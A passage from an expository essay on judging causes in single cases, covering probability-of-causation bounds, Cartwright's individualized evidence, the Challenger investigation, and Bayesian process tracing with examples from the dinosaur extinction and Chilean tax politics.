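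In *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained single values by using information on a second outcome and making further modelling assumptions. They estimated that 71 percent of lung cancers in people with both exposures would not have happened if either exposure had been absent. In about 4 percent, either exposure alone would have been enough, and in fewer than 3 percent the cancer would have developed without either exposure. The remaining 22 percent needed one particular exposure but not the other.

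A cancer that needed both exposures counts in full towards the PC of each, so the two figures can add up to more than 1. On these estimates, PC is at least 0.78 for smoking and at least 0.78 for asbestos. Dawid and colleagues point out that both claims can be true, but the figures should not be treated as shares of the blame. A cancer that either exposure alone would have caused counts towards neither PC, just as neither the lightning nor the match passes the but-for test for the forest fire.

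### Exposures that bring a disease forward

Greenland and Robins objected that an exposure can harm everyone who gets a disease while barely changing the risk ratio. Suppose that, in an unexposed group of 10,000 people, 100 fall ill at each age from 50 to 79, and that exposure would make each of these 3,000 people fall ill exactly one year sooner.

By age 70, 2,000 of the unexposed people would have fallen ill, compared with 2,100 if they had all been exposed. The risk ratio is 1.05. The exposure never prevents the illness, so PC is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.05. Over a whole lifetime, the risk ratio is 1 and PC is 0. Yet all 3,000 people lost a year of health because of the exposure.

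The formula is correct if the question is whether the person would have escaped the disease by a certain age, but not if the question is whether the exposure made them ill when it did. Dawid and Musio note that for an outcome nobody escapes, such as death, we might instead ask whether it would have come later. In 1999 Greenland described calculating PC from the risk ratio as a methodological error that had become a social problem.

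Recording everyone's age at diagnosis would help, but it wouldn't settle how many people the exposure affected. In the example, exposed people fall ill at ages 49 to 78, with 100 new cases at each age. This pattern would appear if the exposure brought every case forward by a year. It would also appear if the exposure affected only 100 people, who fell ill at 49 instead of 79, and made no difference to the other 2,900. The share of cases that the exposure brought forward could therefore be anything from 1 in 30 to all of them. To narrow this down, we would need to know how the exposure causes the disease. An exposure that speeds up a process already under way in everyone would fit the highest share, and one that is dangerous only to a rare susceptible group would fit the lowest.

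### If chance decides who recovers

The calculations also treat each person's two outcomes as already fixed. But perhaps Ann had some chance of recovering with aspirin and a smaller chance without it. Allowing for this possibility, Robins and Greenland showed in 1989 that even the average PC among exposed cases can't be worked out from epidemiological data, because it depends on unknown mechanisms and on how much people differ in their background risk.

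A model from Dawid and Musio makes it easier to see why. In this model, the actual and imagined worlds share some facts about the person, u, and chance does the rest separately in each world. PC is then

PC = Σ P(Y = 0 | X = 0, u) P(Y = 1 | X = 1, u) P(u) / Σ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, u) P(u)

if people's choice of treatment doesn't depend on u. The formula averages the chance of not recovering without aspirin, giving more weight to the kinds of people who are likely to recover with it.

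If everyone has the same 30 percent chance of recovery with aspirin and the same 12 percent chance without it, Ann's recovery gives us no information about what would have happened without the tablet, so her PC is 0.88. Suppose instead that 12 percent of people always recover, while the rest never recover without aspirin and have about a 20 percent chance with it. The trial results would be the same, but PC would be 0.60, because 12 of every 30 people who recover after taking aspirin would have recovered anyway.

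Rerunning the chance process in the imagined world can also give absurd results. Suppose a sugar pill has no effect on anyone, and a disease strikes 3 percent of people whether or not they take the pill. If everyone has the same risk and the imagined world has a fresh draw, a person who took the pill and fell ill would have had a 97 percent chance of staying well without it, so the formula gives the pill a PC of 0.97. Nobody would accept that the pill probably caused the disease. As with the coin toss, the model must be leaving out something that should stay the same in both worlds.

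### Is there a true value?

Pearl and Dawid disagree about what this uncertainty means. For Pearl, the background factors in a person's case determine which of the four response patterns that person has. On this view, there is a fact about whether the aspirin cured Ann, and PC measures our uncertainty about it.

Dawid and Musio doubt that such a complete set of background factors is realistic, and say it would have to be "fantastically rich". They add that Pearl's model and the chance-based model may both give misleadingly precise answers. In their view, we partly choose what the imagined world shares with the actual one, so a single value for PC is partly a product of the model.

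Dawid and Pearl disagree much less about the calculations. In *On the Causes of Effects*, Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2015) replied to Pearl in Pearl's notation to make clear where the two approaches differed. Tian and Pearl drop Dawid's condition that Ann's choice of treatment gives no further clue to her response, but they need a second set of data on people who chose as she did. Both sets of limits hold whether a person's outcomes are fixed or partly random, because both kinds of model reduce to a set of probabilities for the same two potential outcomes.

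Pearl's view seems right for a broken bottle, and probably for a headache, where it is reasonable to think Ann's physical condition largely determined what would have happened without the tablet. Dawid's doubts are more serious where chance may really play a part, as when radiation damages a cell that later becomes cancerous. There may then be no fact about whether the same person would have developed cancer without the exposure. In either case, we can defend the range without settling the dispute, but defending a single number inside it requires us to justify assumptions the data can't confirm.

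A range for the probability of causation may not be enough for someone who has to decide. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must rule on the balance of probabilities when the best analysis puts that probability between 0.4 and 0.8. More data of the same kind would make the two limits more accurate but would not narrow the range.

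## What evidence can be found in the case itself?

When population data give only a wide range for the probability of causation, a judge needs another kind of evidence, and the obvious place to look is the case itself. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, says she knows that her cat stole a pork chop from the frying pan while she wasn't looking. She worked this out without comparing her kitchen to an identical one with no cat. Juries likewise convict defendants without consulting an otherwise identical case in which the defendant did nothing.

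Cartwright rejects two assumptions that lead many people in medicine and social policy to doubt that we can reliably judge causes in single cases. The first is that a cause must pass the but-for test. Preemption, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, is a counterexample. The second is that we can find out whether a cause passes the test only by comparing similar cases with and without it. Cartwright points out that we already stake lives on judgments about single cases. After investigators traced the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a failed seal, NASA redesigned the booster rockets and launched five more people.

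### Somebody, or this person?

Cartwright thinks randomized trials do give evidence about single cases, but she calls it anonymous. She writes the outcome for each person i as

O(i) = α(i) × T(i) + W(i)

T(i) is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not. W(i) covers causes unrelated to the treatment. α(i) covers what she calls support factors, the other things the treatment needs to work, as a match needs oxygen to light. It is also the individual effect, because the outcome changes by α(i) when T(i) goes from 0 to 1.

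If the two groups in a trial are truly balanced, the difference between their average outcomes is the average of α. When that average is above zero, α must be above zero for at least one person, so the treatment worked for somebody, but the trial doesn't show who. Cartwright calls this "Where's Wally?" evidence, after the children's books in which readers look for one figure hidden in a crowd.

Individualized evidence is about one identified person or thing. It can show that a treatment worked in one patient without giving any reason to think it would work in the next.

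### A catalogue of clues

Cartwright compiled a list of the kinds of individualized evidence used in fields such as engineering and fault diagnosis. She illustrates it with an invented case in which she accidentally swallows poison and then takes a strong emetic, a drug that causes vomiting. She vomits violently and has no serious symptoms afterwards. The question is whether the emetic saved her.

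| Kind of evidence | What to ask | The emetic |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination of alternatives | Could anything else have produced the outcome? | Few people survive this poison. She took no antidote and had no acquired tolerance. |
| Character of the effect | Did it have the right timing, size and manner? | She had only the symptoms that the remaining poison would cause, at the right time. |
| Side effects | Are there traces we would expect only if the cause did the work? | Her vomit contained a lot of poison. |
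| Support factors | Was everything in place that the cause needed? | She took the emetic before absorbing much poison. |
| Intermediate steps | Did the expected stages occur in between? | She vomited. |

Cartwright calls elimination indirect evidence, because it comes from examining everything except the suspected cause. A randomized trial also works by elimination, since it spreads the other possible causes evenly between the groups. The other four kinds of evidence are direct, and researchers don't usually look for them in trials.

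### Why the clues count as evidence

Cartwright (2015), in *Single Case Causes*, argues that each clue is evidence because it tells us something about the structural equations that hold for this person in this situation. A simplified version of her equations for the emetic is:

vomiting = emetic or V

recovery = (little poison absorbed and vomiting) or R

V is any other cause of vomiting, and R is any other cause of recovery. If we substitute the first equation into the second, we get

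recovery = (little absorbed and emetic) or (little absorbed and V) or R

When she took the emetic helps show whether she had absorbed little poison. If she hadn't vomited, the emetic could not have saved her. Checking for antidotes can show whether R is true, and checking for spoiled food can show whether V is true. If V and R are both false, only the first bracket is left, so the emetic must have been responsible. The equations imply what would have happened without the emetic, but nobody has to observe it.

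These clues differ in strength. Ruling out every alternative cause settles the question, but finding an intermediate step does not, because something else may have produced that step. Cartwright therefore adds a sixth kind of evidence, that each stage produced the next. In the emetic case, it would help to know that the time between the dose and the vomiting was about how long emetics usually take to work.

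She also treats the poison in the vomit as conclusive. In one of her equations, the measured amount of poison appears if and only if the patient took the emetic and had absorbed little poison. This seems too strong, because if spoiled food had made the patient vomit at the same moment, the vomit would have contained just as much poison. So the poison is good evidence that vomiting saved the patient, but it doesn't show that the emetic caused the vomiting.

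### The loss of the Challenger

Cartwright mentions the Challenger disaster only briefly, but its investigators used every kind of evidence in her catalogue. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. The boosters were steel tubes assembled from segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint.

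The Commission considered every part of the shuttle that might have failed and ruled out all but the joint in the right-hand booster. The main engines ran normally until their fuel pressure dropped in the last second. A hydrogen leak at liftoff would have caught fire and produced dense smoke and open flames, but nobody saw any. A large crack in the booster's solid fuel would have kept the pressure high for about 60 seconds, but it stayed high for no more than 24. A hole more than an inch wide in the booster's steel wall would have burst the whole casing within milliseconds.

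Film and radio data also gave the Commission a detailed record of the intermediate steps:

| Seconds after ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Smoke spurts from near the joint |
| 58.8 | A small flame appears in about the same place |
| 60 | Pressure in the right booster falls below pressure in the left |
| 64.7 | The flame changes shape and color as it mixes with hydrogen from the fuel tank |
| 72.2 | The booster's lower strut gives way and the booster starts to swing |
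| 73.1 | The hydrogen tank fails |

The smoke came in three or four puffs a second, close to the rate at which the structure was vibrating and the joint was flexing. Its black color suggested burning grease, insulation and rubber. The Rogers Commission checked films of earlier launches and found no smoke like it. Salvage teams later recovered pieces from both sides of the joint, with a large hole burned at the point on the booster's circumference where the flame had appeared. The wreckage of the orbiter, which carried the crew, was scorched on the right side but not on the left.

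The support factors were harder to establish. When a booster ignites, pressure widens the gap at each joint, and the O-rings have to spring back quickly enough to keep the gap sealed. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch, and the Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint was at about 28°F. In tests, a compressed O-ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F.

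The size of the gap also mattered. The average gap in the failed joint was probably 0.004 inches, which squeezed the rings tightly. Test seals with that gap failed at 25°F and did not work consistently below 55°F. With a gap of 0.020 inches, most seals held even at 25°F.

All this makes an overwhelming case that a leak at the joint destroyed the shuttle, but a weaker case that the cold caused the leak. Other joints on both boosters had similar gaps and temperatures, and investigators saw no leak from any of them, so cold and a tight gap may not have been enough by themselves. Ice in the joint may have made the difference, or the putty inside it may have delayed the gas pressure that was meant to push the O-ring into place. Tests showed that either could stop a ring from sealing, but the Commission couldn't tell whether either had done so. It blamed a design that was "unacceptably sensitive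 to a number of factors", including temperature.

### Where do the equations come from?

The Commission learned how O-rings behave from laboratory tests and earlier flights. Every previous launch below 61°F had left signs of heat damage on at least one O-ring, while only four of the 21 warmer launches had. Similarly, we know that vomiting is the step to look for after an emetic because other people have taken emetics. Individualized evidence may therefore seem to be just another form of knowledge about populations.

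Cartwright admits that her method won't work if we know nothing about how an effect of this kind comes about. But she thinks that we are rarely so ignorant and that a rough theory is often enough. If a theory correctly predicts the timing, the steps and the side effects in one case, this supports both the theory and the causal claim about that case, though it can't prove either.

Cartwright also argues that general knowledge is not enough without local facts. Knowing the laws of electromagnetism won't tell you how to repair your Christmas tree lights. In a deliberately simplified example, she describes how California cut class sizes in 1996 after a good randomized trial in Tennessee had found that children learned more in smaller classes. California made the change quickly, without enough trained teachers or classrooms, and learning did not improve across the state. Poor teaching and crowded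 rooms may have cancelled out the benefit of smaller classes. Researchers could have foreseen this problem by studying California's schools, but not from the Tennessee trial.

Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Generic versus Single-case Causality*, use the term "top-down" for the view that we first learn what causes what in general and then apply that knowledge to single cases using local evidence. Much of Cartwright's method looks top-down in practice, although her equations describe one individual. She is right that judging a single case doesn't require a matching case for comparison, but it may still require knowledge gained from other cases.

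### Is the true cause on the list?

We can eliminate only the explanations somebody has thought of, so the one that remains may be the best of a bad lot. This is van Fraassen's objection to reasoning like Sherlock Holmes's, that once we have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth, however improbable. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), a reply that van Fraassen co-wrote, points out that even a perfect method of choosing among the available explanations would not solve this problem, because we would still need a reason to think the true one was among them. According to UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the history of science contains influential arguments by elimination that failed because of alternatives nobody could have foreseen.

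Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, replies that we should not infer the best explanation until we have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones. This standard seems reasonable for the Challenger, because engineers had designed the shuttle and knew its parts. It is much harder to meet for a patient with an unexplained illness. Cartwright accepts that we can rarely be sure we have eliminated every alternative, and recommends collecting as many kinds of evidence as possible. The burned hole, for example, would have pointed to the joint even if the Commission had left some other possible failure off its list.

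We can also protect ourselves by drawing a less specific conclusion. Bird's *Eliminative Abduction* illustrates this by comparing two maternity wards in Vienna in the 1840s. Between 1841 and 1846, about 10 percent of mothers died in the ward where medical students worked, compared with 4 percent in the midwives' ward. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis ruled out explanations such as overcrowding, which was no worse in the students' ward, and birthing position, which he changed without reducing the deaths. Then he made the students wash their hands in chlorinated water before examining the women, and the difference nearly disappeared.

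Bird argues that this established something on the students' hands, which washing removed, as the cause of the extra deaths. He says Semmelweis's more specific theory, that the students carried matter from the corpses they dissected, was strictly speaking false. Similarly, we can be confident that the Challenger joint leaked without knowing whether ice or putty played a part.

### Present, but did it do anything?

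As with Harry's smoking, a suspected cause may have been present without producing the outcome. Cartwright's earlier, more cautious paper, *How Can We Know What Made the Ratman Sick?*, makes the same point about the childhood experiences that psychoanalysts blame for a patient's neurosis.

The paper responds to the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum. He had argued that a tourist who sees foot-shaped marks on a beach can infer that someone walked there, because wind almost never makes such marks. Cartwright replies that the inference is safe only because other causes are rare. If children had pressed foot-shaped molds into the sand for a competition, we would need more evidence that walking made the marks, even if we knew that someone had walked along the beach.

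A missing support factor is therefore stronger evidence against a causal claim than a present one is for it. If the emetic came too late, it can't have saved her, but even if it came in time, something else might have saved her. In her later work, Cartwright claims that finding all the support factors in place is conclusive, because the cause must then produce its effect. That is true only if one of those factors is that nothing else produces the effect first, since Billy's throw had all the others and still didn't cause the effect.

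She replies to a similar objection by saying that when two events were each sufficient, both count as causes. This is a reasonable answer for the lightning and the match, but it doesn't help us rule out Billy's throw. For that, we need evidence that one stage produced the next, such as a film of the rocks or a dent in the wall behind the bottle.

### Stopping and restarting an exposure

Sometimes we can make a cause operate again in the same person. Suppose a woman develops a rash after starting a new drug. The rash clears up when her doctor stops the drug (dechallenge) and returns when the doctor restarts it (rechallenge). Either change might be a coincidence, but the rash is unlikely to follow the drug through several changes by chance. As Cartwright notes, even Grünbaum, who was skeptical of most psychoanalytic case studies, accepted that this kind of design can discredit the idea that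 a patient simply got better.

This is a version of Holland's "scientific solution", which uses what happened on one occasion to infer what would have happened on another. It works only for reversible outcomes, such as a rash. It can't be used for death or for a heart attack, which leaves permanent damage.

The background also has to be stable. If the woman's rash flares up every few days anyway, or if she changes her soap whenever she changes her medicine, the pattern is much weaker evidence about the drug. The response also has to begin soon after she starts the drug and end soon after she stops. If the drug takes months to act or stays in the body for weeks, its effects will carry over from one period into the next.

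Choosing the periods at random helps with the first of these problems. Suppose the doctor randomly picks four weeks out of eight for the drug, and the rash appears in exactly those four. There are 70 ways to choose four weeks from eight, so if the drug had no effect, the chance of this match would be 1 in 70. Ideally, the woman takes identical dummy pills in the other weeks, so that her expectations can't affect the result.

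Evidence from the case itself depends much less on what happens to other people. Cartwright imagines telling a friend, Emily, about a crash diet. Emily objects that such diets never work, and Cartwright replies, "It works for me." She has tried it many times with the same result, and has evidence that the weight loss wasn't a placebo effect and wouldn't have happened anyway. Some trait may make the diet work for everyone who has it, but Cartwright warns that there may be no such trait, and she doesn't need to know of one to claim that the diet works for her.

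A perfect series of tests shows that the drug gives this woman a rash, so her α is not zero, but the original rash may still have had another cause, such as something she ate that day. Another cause is hard to believe if the original rash looked the same as the later ones and appeared equally soon after she took the drug. A more serious limitation is that doctors can't ethically restart a drug that may have nearly killed someone, so this method is often unavailable when the harm was severe.

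## How strongly does a clue confirm or refute an explanation?

Nobody can rerun most past events, so investigators have to choose between explanations using the clues that the events left behind. Cartwright's catalogue is a list of what to look for. To work out how much a clue should change our minds, we can use Bayes's theorem, the rule that earlier gave the chance that someone who had recovered had taken aspirin. For two rival explanations, H₁ and H₂, and a clue, E, it says:

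P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The odds of one explanation against another after seeing a clue (the posterior odds) equal the odds beforehand (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the clue if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

How strongly a clue supports an explanation depends on which rival explanation it is compared with. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) gives the example of a murder in which police find suspect A's glove at the scene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding the glove there is 10 percent if A is guilty and 0.1 percent if a stranger was the killer. The ratio of these chances is 100, so a detective who began with even odds between A and a stranger should now be 99 percent sure it was A.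 But A may have a bitter ex-spouse who still has some of A's clothes. If the ex-spouse killed the victim and wanted to frame A, the chance of finding the glove might be 20 percent. The ratio is then one half, and a detective who began with even odds between A and the ex-spouse should lower their confidence in A's guilt from 50 to 33 percent.

### Four kinds of clue

In political science, process tracing means explaining a single case with evidence from inside it. In 1997, Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how likely we would be to find it if the explanation were true and how likely if it were false. This gives four tests, which Andrew Bennett and David Collier later developed. The probabilities below are invented, and the last two columns assume that we start from even odds.

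| Test | Chance of the clue if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if we find the clue | Belief if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

A hoop test looks for a clue that should almost certainly be there if the explanation is true. If a man committed a murder in Leeds, he was almost certainly in Leeds that day, but so were many innocent people. His presence there is therefore weak evidence of guilt, while proof that he was elsewhere nearly clears him. A smoking gun is a clue that would rarely be there if the explanation were false. Few murderers are still holding the gun when the police arrive, so its absence hardly helps a suspect, but hardly any innocent people are holding one, so its presence is strong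 evidence of guilt.

Before we look for the hoop clue, we have a 77.5 percent chance of finding it, the average of 0.95 and 0.60. If we find it, our belief in the explanation rises from 50 to 61 percent, and if we don't, it falls to 11 percent. Weighted by their chances, these two figures must average 50 percent, because if we expected the search to raise our confidence on balance, we should already be more confident. This is why the result we expect can move our belief only a little, while the surprising result moves it a lot.

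This is also why missing evidence only sometimes matters. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British research center for higher education, repeats an example from Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. If you feel in your pocket for change and find none, that is strong evidence that there isn't any, because you would almost certainly have felt any coins.

Intermediate steps are often hoop clues. *Process tracing*, a chapter in the guide to a program called CausalQueries, works through an imaginary chain with three steps between a cause and an outcome. Each event raises the chance of the next by a third and never prevents it. If we know only that the cause and the outcome both occurred, the probability that one caused the other is 2.4 percent. That probability drops to zero if any step is missing, but rises only to about 6 percent if we find all three. This is because there is an even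 chance that each later event would have happened without the one before it, so the probability that each of the four links was causal is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16.

Real clues vary in strength by degree rather than falling into four kinds. James Mahoney, in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (2012), says that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is enough doubt about them. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluating public programs. Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names, which make a difference of degree look like a difference of type. They point out that Bennett once illustrated a smoking gun with a clue that had a 0.20 probability of being found if the explanation was true and 0.05 if it was false. From even odds, finding that clue would leave a one in five chance that the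 explanation was wrong.

### What killed the dinosaurs?

The philosopher Carol Cleland thinks the search for a smoking gun is typical of sciences that study the distant past. Her example in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (2013) is the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago. Before 1980, the proposed causes included climate change, volcanic eruptions, a pandemic, a nearby supernova, a meteorite and "evolutionary senescence", the idea that a line of animals can grow old and die out. None had strong evidence behind it, and many paleontologists suspected that nobody would ever know the cause.

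In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez reported an unusually high concentration of the metal iridium in the thin layer of sediment that marks the end of the Cretaceous. They had been trying to find out how long the layer took to form. *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002) gives the concentration as ten parts per billion, compared with a background level of about 0.3. Later studies found the same excess around the world.

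The Earth's crust contains little iridium because most of it sank towards the core when the planet formed. Many meteorites contain much more. But volcanoes also bring iridium up from below the crust, and at about the right time, enormous eruptions had covered part of India with lava, forming the Deccan Traps. The iridium therefore made a meteorite impact and volcanic eruptions more likely than the other suspected causes, but it didn't show which of the two was responsible.

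The next clue did decide between them. In 1984, geologists reported that the same layer contained quartz grains with crisscrossing sets of parallel fractures. Only enormous pressure breaks quartz this way, and people had found such grains only in meteorite craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. Some suggested that a massive eruption could also produce them, but fieldwork didn't support this. Other studies cast doubt on whether volcanoes could have spread iridium over the whole planet. Most geologists now accepted that a huge meteorite had hit the Earth.

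Cleland says that the iridium had no bearing on whether a pandemic killed the dinosaurs, since one could have struck shortly before or after the impact. In her view, paleontologists dropped the pandemic explanation only because they had a better one. The odds rule suggests that the iridium did count against a pandemic, because a clue can make an explanation much less likely without contradicting it. If a disease killed the dinosaurs, a worldwide layer of iridium at exactly the level where they disappeared would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a meteorite killed them, the layer is much less surprising.

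The meteorite could also have hit the Earth without causing the extinction. The fossil record was too coarse to distinguish deaths within a few years from deaths spread over 10,000 or even 500,000 years, and some fossils suggested that the extinctions were well under way before the impact. The paleontologist Peter Ward looked for ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of the squid, in the cliffs around the Bay of Biscay. In Spain, the last ones he could find were 10 meters below the boundary, so they seemed to have died out tens of thousands of years before the impact. A short distance up the coast, in France, he found plenty within a meter of the boundary.

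Botanists found an equally sudden change in plants. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant right up to the boundary, and above it fern spores replace the pollen. Ferns quickly colonize devastated land, as botanists had seen after Mount St. Helens erupted. This evidence persuaded most paleontologists that the impact had caused the extinction.

Ward's discovery of ammonites just below the boundary in France counted for much more than his failure to find them at that level in Spain, for the same reason that a smoking gun counts for more than its absence. Most of the boundary layer has eroded away or is still buried, so he could easily have missed ammonites that lived until the impact. But if ammonites had died out long before the impact, he should not have found them just below the boundary anywhere.

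Geologists also found a crater of the right age, Chicxulub, on the coast of Mexico's Yucatan Peninsula. They generally agreed that not finding one would have been only weak evidence against the impact, because the meteorite could well have landed in the ocean, where movements of the sea floor would probably have destroyed the crater.

Cleland concludes that researchers who study the distant past rarely reject a hypothesis because a prediction fails. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, objects that her case for playing down prediction in these sciences depends on too narrow a view of what prediction is. They may disagree less than it seems, since researchers can still use a vague prediction to decide where to dig.

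She also argues that smoking guns for past events are likely to exist. A baseball that breaks a window scatters dozens of pieces of glass, and a few of them are enough to show what happened. Predicting an event from its causes is usually much harder, because each cause produces the event only in combination with many others. Forber and Griffith are more cautious. They use the same extinction to argue that a claim about the deep past has strong support only if several independent lines of evidence agree on it.

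In 2010, a team of 32 scientists reviewed 20 years of research and concluded that the impact was still the best explanation. The argument about volcanoes went on, and in 2020 the blog Why Evolution Is True discussed a new study that again favored the asteroid over the Deccan eruptions.

### Why did Chile's right accept a tax reform?

In *A Tale of Two Cultures* (2012), the political scientists Gary Goertz and James Mahoney describe two research traditions in their field. Quantitative researchers usually estimate average effects across many cases, while qualitative researchers usually try to explain what happened in a few cases. Roughly, the first group studies the effects of causes and the second studies the causes of effects. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky, in *Reverse Causal Questions*, says he is breaking the norms of mainstream comparative politics by arguing that ethnic voting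 explains the result of a single election in Malaysia.

Fairfield and Charman apply Bayes's theorem to a question from the qualitative tradition. In 2005, Chile abolished a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich, and the right-wing opposition accepted the change. Fairfield's explanation is that the president had cornered the opposition. During that year's election campaign, the right's candidate blamed the government for Chile's inequality. The president replied that the subsidy was part of the problem and publicly challenged the right to help abolish it.

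They compare this explanation with two others. One is that Chile's political institutions encourage parties to cooperate. The other is that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose than before, because fewer of their assets qualified for the subsidy.

They measure the weight of each clue in decibels, the unit for loudness:

weight = 10 × log₁₀ [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and a ratio of 1 is 0. We can add the weights of successive clues instead of multiplying their ratios. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive, which is the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. The hoop clue in the earlier table has a weight of only 2 decibels if we find it, and −9 if we don't.

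Here are the weights they give to two clues in favor of Fairfield's explanation.

| Clue | Against cooperative institutions | Against supporters' weaker interests |
|---|---|---|
| Government insiders said the right had blocked the same measure several times before | 30 | 3 |
| The former president and a finance official said the argument about inequality had forced the right to agree | 10 | 10 |
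| Total | 40 | 13 |

The first clue is strong evidence against the institutional explanation, because the institutions had not changed since the right's earlier refusals. It is weak evidence against the explanation based on supporters' interests, because those interests might have declined until the subsidy was no longer worth fighting over.

The second clue carries only moderate weight, although it seems to show the cause at work directly. Government politicians have a reason to tell this story even if it is false, because it makes them look clever and their opponents look selfish. Fairfield and Charman therefore define the evidence as the fact that the politicians told the story, and ask how likely they would be to tell it under each explanation.

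If the three explanations start out equally likely, these two clues raise the probability of Fairfield's explanation to about 95 percent. The probability of the explanation based on supporters' interests falls to about 5 percent, and that of the one based on institutions falls to about 1 in 10,000. The full analysis adds another rival explanation and four more clues.

### Adding data from other cases

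Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, try to join the two traditions. They sort cases into the four types represented by Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, which they call beneficial, adverse, destined and chronic. Data on many people help us estimate the odds that someone who took aspirin and recovered is like Ann, whom it cured, rather than Carla, who would have recovered anyway. A clue about that person can then change the odds.

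If we assume that aspirin never prolongs a headache, the trial implies a 60 percent probability that aspirin cured our patient, or prior odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose that relief comes within half an hour in 60 percent of the headaches that aspirin cures, but in only 20 percent of those that would have ended anyway. If our patient's relief came that quickly, the odds triple to 4.5 to 1, and the probability that aspirin was the cause rises to 82 percent. If relief took longer, the probability falls to 43 percent.

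Researchers often find a correlation across many cases and then use process tracing to check whether the proposed mechanism operated in a particular case (Wang 2026). Humphreys and Jacobs instead analyze all the data together, so clues from a few cases can also change the estimates of the average effect and of how informative the clues are. They applied the method to the origins of electoral systems and the causes of civil war.

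Their later book, *Integrated Inferences*, uses explicit causal models. In one example, from the chapter *Process tracing*, a country with low inequality becomes a democracy, and the question is whether low inequality was the cause. High inequality can prevent democracy by making the elite afraid of it, but it can also provoke mass protests that lead to democracy. International pressure can lead to democracy too. The model starts with a 44 percent probability that low inequality was the cause. This rises to 62 percent if there was no international pressure and falls to 34 percent if there was. Learning that there were protests lowers the probability slightly, from 44 to 39 percent, because protests are another possible cause of the change. These figures come from the program's default assumptions, not from data, but they show how a clue that seems to support an explanation can count against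 it.

Fairfield and Charman think this approach is needlessly complicated for explaining a single case. Nobody can observe which of the four types a case belongs to, and knowing the type would not explain how the cause worked. They prefer to ask directly how probable the evidence is under each explanation.

The two methods also address slightly different questions. Humphreys and Jacobs apply the but-for test, while Fairfield and Charman ask which account of the event is true. The president's challenge may have made the right give in, even if the right would have given in that year anyway for some other reason. Fairfield and Charman's method could support the claim that the challenge made the right give in without ruling out that it would have done so anyway. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022), a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, lists the relationship between the two approaches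 among the questions that need more work.

### Stories made to fit

A common objection to case studies is that a clever author can invent a story to fit any set of facts. Bayes's theorem does not prevent this, but it shows how much prior probability a story should lose when it is tailored to the facts. The account based on the supporters' interests left open when the right would give in. Someone could make it fit the date of the reform perfectly by adding that the right's resistance was bound to collapse in 2005. But if four dates were equally plausible beforehand, the new version deserves only a quarter of the old one's prior probability, which cancels what it gained by fitting the date.

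People are not good at penalizing their own explanations for being changed to fit the evidence. According to TASO, Bennett and Checkel's safeguard is that the more we change a hypothesis to fit awkward evidence, the more important it is to find and test new implications of it. Fairfield and Charman say that anyone who thinks of a new explanation halfway through must reassign the prior probabilities and redo the whole analysis.

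In principle, a clue is equally strong evidence whether it was found before or after the explanation was proposed. As Cleland points out, Ward's ammonites would have been just as good evidence if he had found them by accident. Evidence found later is still a useful check, because nobody can have shaped the explanation to fit it.

### Clues that depend on each other

Another way to overrate an explanation is to count the same information twice. Suppose a newspaper reports in May that a minister took a bribe, and in December an official tells a researcher the same thing. If each report favors the bribery explanation by 10 to 1, it is tempting to multiply them and get 100 to 1. But the official may have read the newspaper. The correct rule is

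P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H)

so we have to ask how likely the official was to say this given that the newspaper had already said it. If the official would have repeated the article whether or not it was true, the second ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 10 to 1.

Fairfield and Charman treated the accounts of the former president and the finance official as one clue because members of the same government would probably tell the same story whichever explanation was right. Fairfield and Charman admit that working out how clues depend on each other can be extremely hard, and that researchers may not be able to do it fully.

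### Rivals that nobody has described

Some analysts compare an explanation only with its negation. Fairfield and Charman object that we can't estimate the chance of finding A's glove if A is innocent until we know who else might be guilty. With the invented numbers from before, the glove is almost no evidence against A if the ex-spouse and the stranger are equally likely alternatives, but it favors A's guilt by more than 30 to 1 if the ex-spouse accounts for only 1 percent of the probability that A is innocent.

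They recommend listing specific rivals, only one of which can be true. This seems to rule out events with several causes, and in his *2019 Addendum*, Collier welcomes Sherry Zaks's argument that rival explanations need not exclude each other. Bennett replies that explanations can exclude each other even if they share causes. For example, a car may not start because the spark plug and the fuel line are both partly blocked, or because only the spark plug is. Both explanations include the spark plug, but at most one of them is right.

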